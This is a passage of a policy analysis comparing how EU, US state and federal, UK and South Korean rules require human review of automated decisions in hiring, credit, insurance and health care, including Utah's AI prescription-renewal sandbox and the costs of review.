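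Whether this weakens protection depends on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence. Writing one file instead of two saves the manufacturer work, and patients are no less protected if that file contains the same information. But a law written for conventional devices might require a safety file without requiring anyone to check whether the software works equally well for different groups of patients. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, so the Commission would have to keep the AI Act's duty to check this.

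Machinery gets a larger exemption. The omnibus moves it out of the main part of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028 that reflect the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. The maker of an industrial robot will therefore still have to design it so that people can intervene. But the duties to be carried over don't include Article 26, so a factory that uses the robot will have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to oversee it, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

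One relaxation could improve protection. To test whether software treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs data on people's ethnicity, which the GDPR strictly limits. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus gives deployers, and providers of other AI systems, the same permission. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, must record why other data wouldn't do, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The retailer could use such data to check its own rankings for bias, but the omnibus doesn't require it to. Rotterdam's experience with its welfare-fraud model suggests that many organisations won't check unless they have to.

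The package also added to the Act a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which is subject to some conditions, has applied since 2 December 2026.

### What survived

The omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so the vendor's duty to design for oversight and the retailer's duty to assign competent overseers will apply from December 2027. The amended Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 26, which could help employers work out how much time and authority a recruiter needs.

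However, many hiring systems may be exempt from both articles because they are older products. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 Act contained this exemption too, but the omnibus moved the cut-off for hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027. According to the preamble, a vendor that lawfully sells even one copy before the cut-off, for example in November 2027, can keep selling the same design to other customers without meeting the new requirements.

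The exemption also covers deployers, so the retailer would have no duty under the Act to assign an overseer or to tell applicants about the software. A city council that used the same software would have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changed, because the Act sets that deadline for providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities.

It is hard to know how many products will stay exempt for long. AI is improving so quickly that a vendor who froze its design in 2027 would soon lose customers to better products. But vendors have a reason to describe each update as minor, and it isn't clear whether retraining a model on new applicants changes its design significantly. A narrow reading of "significant" could leave the Act's hiring rules with little effect for years.

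### Too little relief, or too much delay?

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus barely changed this. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time. (She puts the delay for listed uses at 17 months, but the Official Journal's dates make it 16.)

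She is largely right about the hiring vendor. Nearly all its duties remain, and a shorter form doesn't make any of the required tests cheaper. Her description fits machinery makers less well, because most of the Act no longer applies to them, and it may be wrong for small firms if the guidelines on quality management are generous. But if the main problem was missing standards, as lawmakers claimed, more time was the right remedy. Rewriting the requirements would have forced the standards organisations to redo some of their work.

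Civil society groups object that the delay postpones protection for people whom these systems already assess. Under the original timetable, the retailer would have had to start telling applicants about its software in August 2026, unless the software was old enough to be exempt. Now an applicant may go through all of 2027 without learning that software ranked her. The harm from the delay is easy to overlook because nobody can count the errors that an overseer would have caught, and the evidence on reviewers suggests that there could be few where employers give reviewers too little time or information. But lawmakers could have let the duty to inform applicants start on time, because it costs very little and doesn't depend on a technical standard.

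### When is a credit score a decision?

In the meantime, people affected by automated decisions rely mainly on the GDPR. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union broadly interpreted the GDPR's Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to lend to.

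The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22, and the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked.

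The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If a bank clerk signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the agency that calculated the score has already made an automated decision. The same reasoning could apply to a recruitment platform that scores candidates and sells the results to employers.

The court didn't say how closely a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A recruiter who never interviews anyone below the top 100 is close to the facts of the case, while one who regularly picks 20 people from further down the list is not. Regulators or later courts will have to decide where the threshold lies.

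### The plan to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate data omnibus that would amend the GDPR. Article 22 is currently written as a right with exceptions. The proposal would reword it to say that organisations may make solely automated decisions only in the situations the article already lists.

That part would largely confirm how regulators already apply the article. Another part would change more by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

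Reading the retailer's 2,000 applications at six minutes each would take one recruiter 200 hours, or about five weeks. Under the current text, a regulator can object that automation wasn't necessary because the retailer could have paid for those five weeks, but that objection would fail under the proposed text.

Rejected applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention and contest the result. But the proposal would replace a check before the decision with a review on request, and few people requested a review even when American insurers refused them nursing care. The change would help employers who lack the resources to read every application and disadvantage applicants who don't know they can object.

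The Council seems to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent removal from the Council's first compromise text. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised draft of 27 May restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction.

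Progress on the data omnibus has been much slower than on the AI omnibus. In late June the Council of the EU took the data omnibus off its agenda after eight governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Czech technology association AAVIT. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two days later the privacy group noyb attacked that position in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), but its main complaint was about a different clause, which it says would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful.

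Parliament had no position on the Digital Omnibus when *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported on the Council's agreement on 25 October. Its members still had a lot to settle, and noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), published by netzpolitik.org on 17 November, still described the GDPR changes as planned. It reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

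As of December 2026, the rewording of Article 22 is only a proposal. If the Council's October position omits it, as its earlier drafts did, the change can return only if Parliament asks for it or negotiators revive it in the final talks. Until a change is adopted, the 2016 text applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

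## How have the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea struck the balance?

These countries' laws differ in when a person must act, what counts as acting, what the organisation must record, and who is exempt. The rules vary a good deal even within the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on automated decisions and states have written their own.

### The US government's rules for its own AI

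Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB supervises agencies for the president, and in the memorandum its director, Vought (2025), orders them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that slow the adoption of AI. The administration later asked businesses which rules hinder AI, but it kept quite demanding rules for its own use of AI.

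The memo's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit and public services. The memo presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and screening applicants for federal jobs. A system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the label by adding a reviewer.

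Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it and, when appropriate, offer the people it affects "timely human review and a chance to appeal".

The official signs for the system as a whole, so one person can be accountable for 100,000 benefit decisions without reading any of them. This costs far less than requiring a signature on every case, and the official signs early enough that refusing could still prevent the harm.

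The memo is much vaguer about oversight of individual decisions, which only has to be "suitable" for the use. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act too quickly to wait for a person's approval. The memo doesn't specify how closely a person must review slower decisions, such as those on benefits.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots "of limited scale and duration" are exempt without a waiver, but the memo sets no maximum scale or duration. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

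Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices, and had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply. But enforcement is internal, and the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone denied an appeal can't rely on it in court. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Income averaging like Robodebt's would therefore fall outside the memo, just as it might fall outside the EU's AI Act.

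### Colorado gives up on prevention

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The law aimed to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It would have required employers, lenders and other deployers to manage the risks of their systems and carry out impact assessments. It would also have let people appeal an adverse decision to a human where technically feasible.

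Colorado's legislature first postponed the state's AI Act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that singled out Colorado's law and called for a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, and that Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement.

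Lisa Frizell, the minority leader in Colorado's senate, also opposed the Act, saying it would have "a chilling effect on attracting tech businesses" and had driven some away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*. Some companies may well have reacted to the prospect of the Act. But its duties never applied, so Colorado abandoned them without learning what they would cost or whether they would reduce discrimination.

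The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. The law concentrates instead on what people can do after a decision goes against them.

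If the Irish retailer were hiring in Denver, it would have to tell applicants that it used ranking software. It would also have to explain the software's role to rejected applicants in plain language within 30 days. They could then correct factual mistakes in their data, though not the score itself, and ask for human review. The retailer would have to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This wording may let it refuse a review because of the cost, whereas the 2024 Act's exception was for reviews that were technically infeasible.

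When a review does take place, the standard is fairly high. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to conduct the review. She must consider the relevant available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". She must also know what the system is for, where it is unreliable and which factors produced the result. The statute doesn't set a minimum time for the review.

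Vendors and deployers must keep, for at least three years, records that show they complied, which is much longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs. But the law doesn't expressly list an applicant's score among those records.

### What would a review in Colorado involve?

The attorney general must adopt rules to fill in the details by 1 January 2027. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the following:

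- where feasible, the reviewer did not make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did;
- no automated decision-making technology helps with the review;
- the company suspends the adverse decision during the review where possible, and answers within 45 days;
- the company records who reviewed the case, when, with what evidence and why they reached their conclusion.

Under the draft, a company that refuses a review has to prove that the review would be commercially unreasonable, given the harm, the company's size and the cost. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing, the draft presumes that review is reasonable.

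Two of the draft's examples show how much a reviewer's work could vary. In the first, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of rule violations that the tenant has been cleared of. The reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence, since rerunning the software on the same data would only repeat the mistake. In the second, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is below the cut-off. The reviewer can confirm the refusal after checking that the software worked as intended. This keeps reviews cheap where a fixed rule leaves no room for judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence.

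The department revised the draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department published no estimate of the rules' cost and gave companies too little time. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the rules' publication.

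The law covers a decision only if the software materially influenced it, and Crenshaw also objects to when the revised draft presumes that it did. The draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker saw the output, and the decision matched it. A careful reviewer using an accurate system would agree with it most of the time, so the presumption would apply to most of her decisions, as it would to those of a reviewer who approves everything. The Chamber concludes that companies would no longer have a reason to pay for human review.

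That conclusion seems too strong, because under the draft a company can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A company that pays for real reviews would also have to bear the cost of keeping evidence of them. But without the presumption, an applicant would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking, so it makes sense to put the burden on the company, which has the records.

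Three consumer groups submitted comments asking for stronger rules: EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

Some of the statute's exemptions matter more than the details of a review. The statute treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms, and it mostly exempts health-care organisations except when they act as employers. It also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so a benefits agency with a system like Michigan's MiDAS could argue that the law doesn't cover its fraud accusations.

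Enforcement may also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. For 2026–27 the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### California: add a person and leave the rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They cover important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, lending, education and health care, but only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

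Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the test for human involvement. A reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse it together with any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology and, on request, explain how it reached the result. It must also let them opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

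If a recruiter read each application alongside its score, California's rules would not apply to the retailer, but Colorado's law still would if the score affected her choice. If she confirmed 1,900 rejections without reading the applications, she would fail the second condition, and both states' rules would apply. But California doesn't require an opt-out or appeal for tools that only assess how well applicants could do a job, provided the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The retailer could therefore reject all 1,900 applicants automatically and might not owe them a human review.

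California's rules also exempt many smaller businesses. They cover a company only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's rules have no size threshold and include nonprofits.

The agency's first formal draft, published in November 2024, was much broader, also covering software that substantially facilitated a human's decision. Businesses complained that it could apply to spreadsheets and calculators, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The agency's board voted 5–0 in July 2025 to adopt the narrower version, after what IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* calls "heavy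 lobbying" from several sides.

The agency's staff reportedly estimated that narrowing the draft would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. If both estimates concern the same duties, the remaining tenth would bear about 17% of the original cost, so their average cost would rise and the whole saving would come from covering fewer businesses. The estimates don't include the value of the notices and appeals that people lost.

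Companies that remain covered must assess the risks of using the technology. By April 2028, they must send the agency a summary and confirm that they completed the assessments. The agency will learn something about each company's systems, but not about individual decisions.

### Doctors for denials, software for approvals

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The software may still approve care by itself. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also limit automated denials.

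This asymmetry puts human review where errors are least likely to come to light. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, and it has both the data and the motive to find the mistake. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money and harms the patient. Few patients appeal, as the federal data on nursing-facility requests showed.

It also saves most of the cost of human review. If software had correctly approved every nursing-facility request that insurers granted, doctors would have reviewed only the 12% that insurers denied. Patients whose care was approved would have had their answer at once.

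Requiring a doctor's review also changes the insurer's incentives. If the review costs $50, the insurer gains nothing by denying a $40 test. When software can deny claims at almost no cost, even very small claims are worth denying. Requiring a doctor therefore removes the incentive to deny cheap treatments, but it has little effect on the incentive to deny a month of nursing care.

The disadvantage is that wrong approvals can lead to unnecessary operations that injure patients and unnecessary spending that raises everyone's premiums. SB 1120 lets insurers decide whether to review approvals as well.

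SB 1120 would also achieve little if doctors signed denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did. It does require more than a signature. An insurer's software must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances, and regulators can inspect the software. On a plain reading, software that only matched billing codes wouldn't comply. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for a review.

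SB 1120 also leaves out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and the plans that large employers fund themselves. It would therefore not have helped the patients suing over UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts, who had Medicare Advantage.

### The United Kingdom moves the check to afterwards

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit, including Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now let software make most kinds of significant decision about people, as long as they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. They must also tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

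The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation that uses such data needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision.

This could easily complicate hiring. Suppose the applicant with the career gap writes in her application that she was having cancer treatment. If the software processes that sentence to rank her, the retailer is using health data and probably can't reject her automatically. The retailer can still do so if she leaves the gap unexplained. The software would need to recognise such sentences and either ignore them or pass the application to a person.

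Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When an organisation assesses whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful, it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can add detail through regulations. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long advised that token approval doesn't count and that a reviewer must play an active part, weigh the system's recommendation against other information, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

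The Act doesn't create a special duty to log automated decisions, so logging falls under organisations' general duty to show that they comply with data protection law. It also leaves stricter rules for particular fields in place, such as the requirement that a human sign every X-ray report.

The UK's choice makes it possible to compare a check before the decision with an appeal afterwards. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 1,900 rejections are wrong, which is 38 people, and a reviewer spends six minutes on each case and catches half of the errors:

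| Arrangement | Reviews | Hours | Errors corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every rejection first | 1,900 | 190 | 19 | 10 |
| 10% of applicants ask for a review, whether or not the rejection was wrong | 190 | 19 | About 2 | 10 |
| 30% of the wrongly rejected ask, and 10% of the others | About 198 | About 20 | About 6 | About 3.5 |

Appeals cost less in total because few people file them. They are more efficient only if people who suffered an error are more likely to appeal than everyone else. Someone wrongly accused of benefits fraud knows that she is innocent, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether the software misjudged her. The second row may therefore be closer to the applicant's situation than the third. Even in the third row, about 32 of the 38 errors remain, compared with 19 when a person checks every rejection.

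An appeal can also come too late. A lender can reverse a refusal next month, but the retailer may have filled all 40 jobs by then. Colorado's draft would suspend decisions during a review where possible, which could keep a tenant in her home but wouldn't do much for a job applicant.

### South Korea delays the fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets duties that apply to a system whether or not anyone has complained about it. The duties cover high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring, lending and public services.

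South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services based on it, to manage its risks, protect users and ensure that people supervise it. They must also be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically feasible, and keep documents that show what they did. The Act itself contains no detailed test of what a supervisor must be able to do, unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

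The high-impact category may cover few systems for now. When the Act took effect, the science ministry reportedly named highly automated self-driving vehicles as the only clear example on the market. If the ministry keeps to this narrow reading, the duties will cost companies very little and protect very few people.

The penalties are small too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company can be fined for poor supervision only if it ignores a ministry order to fix the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which gives companies time to learn the rules. Korean companies already have to comply but face little risk of a fine before 2027, whereas the EU postponed the duties themselves.

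In South Korea, the right to challenge a decision comes from a different law, the data protection act. Since March 2024, the act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights and, in some cases, refuse to be subject to it.

### The laws side by side

| Law | When must a person act? | What counts as involvement? | What must the organisation record? | Who is excused? |
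|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | During use, as suits the system, and on appeal when appropriate | Not defined | Tests, impact assessment, waivers | Pilots, waived uses, national security systems |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | A trained reviewer with authority considers the evidence and doesn't default to the output | Proof of compliance, for three years | Most health care, many insurers, fraud prevention |
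| California privacy rules | On appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Risk assessment | Smaller businesses, decisions with human involvement, some hiring tools |
| California SB 1120 | Before any denial on medical grounds | A competent licensed clinician decides | Enough for regulators to inspect the software | Medicare Advantage, self-funded employer plans |
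| UK Act of 2025 | On request afterwards; usually beforehand if the data are sensitive | An active reviewer with the authority and competence to disagree | General data protection records | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | While a high-impact system is in use | No detailed test | Documents on safety and supervision | Systems that aren't high-impact, national defence |

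Only SB 1120 always requires a person to be involved before a harmful decision takes effect. The other laws generally let software act first, then rely on supervision of the system or on an appeal.

The rules also differ in whether safeguards still apply once a human reviewer is added. Under M-25-21 and Colorado's law, they can. In California and the UK, the rules on automation no longer cover a decision if the reviewer is involved enough, so the person loses the right to appeal under those rules. An applicant rejected by software alone may therefore get a second look, while one whose recruiter read the application and trusted a bad score does not. That is reasonable if the recruiter catches errors, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that many don't, even when they have the authority to disagree.

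None of these laws expressly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. M-25-21 comes closest by requiring agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact AI.

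## Can the duties protect people at lower cost?

Requiring human review only for denials saves less work when denials are more common. California's rule that a clinician must review an insurer's denials, but not its approvals, costs insurers little because they approve most requests. The same rule would save the Irish retailer almost nothing, because it rejects 1,900 of its 2,000 applicants.

### Which cases should a person see?

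The retailer could have a recruiter read the 200 applications ranked just below the top 100, where a small scoring error is most likely to change the result, and a random 100 of the other 1,700. At six minutes each, this would take 30 hours instead of 190. The retailer needs the random sample because software can badly misjudge an applicant it ranks far below the cut-off.

This would do little directly for the applicant with the career gap. If the software ranked her 1,200th, she would have about a 6% chance that anyone read her application. She would benefit mainly if the recruiter noticed a pattern in the sample and the retailer then fixed the software and ranked everyone again. But if 5% of applicants have career gaps, a random sample of 100 would include about five of them, too few to reveal anything but a drastic fault. The retailer should therefore sample more heavily from groups it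 has reason to worry about. It would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the 1,600 people it rejected unread.

A company can also send a person the cases in which the AI's stated confidence falls below a threshold, but it has to choose that threshold. Chatrath and colleagues choose it using one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on a separate set. Otherwise, the threshold could look good only because it happened to suit the cases used to choose it. Even a well-tested threshold can fail later if the company updates the AI or starts receiving different kinds of cases.

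### Requiring a result instead of a person

Chatrath and colleagues wrote their method for companies, but it also shows how a law could require a result and leave the amount of human review open:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is a rule for when a person reviews the AI's work, C is the total cost, R is the share of cases that the AI and its reviewers together get right, and Y is the required share. A regulator would set Y, and each company would look for the cheapest review rule that reaches it. If no rule did, the company couldn't use the AI. A better AI would need fewer reviewers, so the burden would fall without a change in the law.

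The exemption for driverless trucks already works partly like this, since it sets a brightness and a time limit for the beacons and doesn't require a person to switch them on.

Such a rule protects people only from the errors it measures. A system could reach a high average while making its few mistakes on the sickest patients, so a regulator would also need a limit on severe errors, which the method allows for. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one.

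Rules that require results work better for medical scans than for hiring, where mistaken rejections rarely come to light. Such rules also can't replace the duty to give reasons for rejecting a job applicant or refusing credit.

### Waiving the rules for a trial

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision while some of the usual rules don't apply. Arizona, Delaware and Texas have active programmes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run its own sandbox. The office's most disputed trial lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions.

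The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic or against a clinician who is merely named as the prescriber on the AI's prescription renewals. This waiver gives up much of the protection that comes from a doctor's licence, but under the agreement patients keep every legal remedy against the company and privacy law still applies.

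That right is untested. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the legal scholar Mello says courts have not yet worked out how liability applies, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it.

The agreement also changes who gets the records. Doctronic's AI is exempt from the usual telehealth duty to create medical records and make them available to each patient. But the company must report to the state every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. The regulator can therefore see patterns it would never see in ordinary practice, but a patient who wants to contest a refusal may have less evidence.

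The state can end the agreement at any time, but it can't waive federal law, so the trial also depends on the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### How Utah plans to loosen oversight

The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI verifies the existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The pilot also excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular lab tests, Medical Economics (2026) reports. The AI must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician,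 and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. The patient numbers below come from Healthesystems, and the sampling rate from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*:

| Phase | Patients | When a physician checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
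| Two | Next 1,000 | Soon after the AI issues it |
| Three | Everyone after that | Only in a random sample of about 10% |

Accounts of the first number differ, and Dinsmore puts it at 250 renewals for each class of drug. If 250 patients each renewed one drug instead, physicians would see little more than one case per drug on average. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors across all drugs could be as high as about 1.2%. With 250 renewals per class, the same limit would apply to each class separately, which is much stronger evidence.

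In phase three, catching rare errors depends heavily on luck. If the AI issues 10,000 renewals and ten are dangerous, a 10% sample would include one of the ten on average, with about a 35% chance of including none.

### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians therefore disagreed with about six or seven recommended renewals per 100 cases. In phase three, most of those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

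The disagreements may not have been dangerous, since State of Utah slides describe the risk in these cases as generally mild. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately tricking the AI.

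The 91% is hard to interpret. Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments, though the state has started an independent review. If they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias could have led them to approve renewals they would otherwise have refused. The figure also has no obvious benchmark. The AI is doing very well if two physicians who separately assess the same request agree 90% of the time, but not if they agree 99% of the time. Utah could measure how often physicians agree by having two of them separately judge a sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer.

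Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The pilot's figure for renewing prescriptions, a different task, was lower, which suggests that regulators should test each use separately.

### What the medical bodies object to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", according to TechTarget. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This reason holds for phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to phase three.

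The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians objects more specifically that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It adds that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Another risk is that no one has complete information about the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who first prescribed a drug may not know that the AI has renewed it, although Doctronic sends its data to a national database that doctors' record systems can consult. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require the AI to have access to patients' existing health records. The state's slides list changes to the pilot,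 including better access to records, outside validation of the data and the removal of one drug.

These objections are strongest if the alternative is a doctor who talks to the patient. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and someone who can't get a renewal in time may skip doses. The important comparison is therefore between the health of patients who use the AI and that of similar patients who use the ordinary system, and the AI's agreement with a physician is weak evidence about either group's health.

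Utah has approved more trials. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's agreement covers some psychiatric drugs and requires the AI to hand over to a clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. Mello warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned.

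Staged oversight can make sense despite these problems, because it uses doctors' time when regulators know least about the AI. But the evidence from phase one is about the version that doctors checked, so a major update should send the AI back to phase one. If a company makes major updates often, its AI might never leave that phase.

### Testing the people who check

Utah's agreement rates measure the AI against physicians without checking how reliable the physicians are. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether oversight works.

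An auditor with a checklist could check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer such as a recruiter could pass on every point and still miss most of the AI's errors. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which overseers work with the AI for a set time, and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. This gives much better evidence but requires expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace, a new version of the software or different staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

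The retailer could run a fairly simple experiment. A tester would put 100 applications with known software faults, such as a misread date or a missing qualification, into the recruiter's queue along with 100 correct ones. The correct ones are there to measure how often she overturns a good result. At six minutes each, the test takes 20 hours. If she catches 50 of the 100 faults, her true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Under the invented costs used earlier, review pays for itself above about 35%, so that result would justify keeping her.

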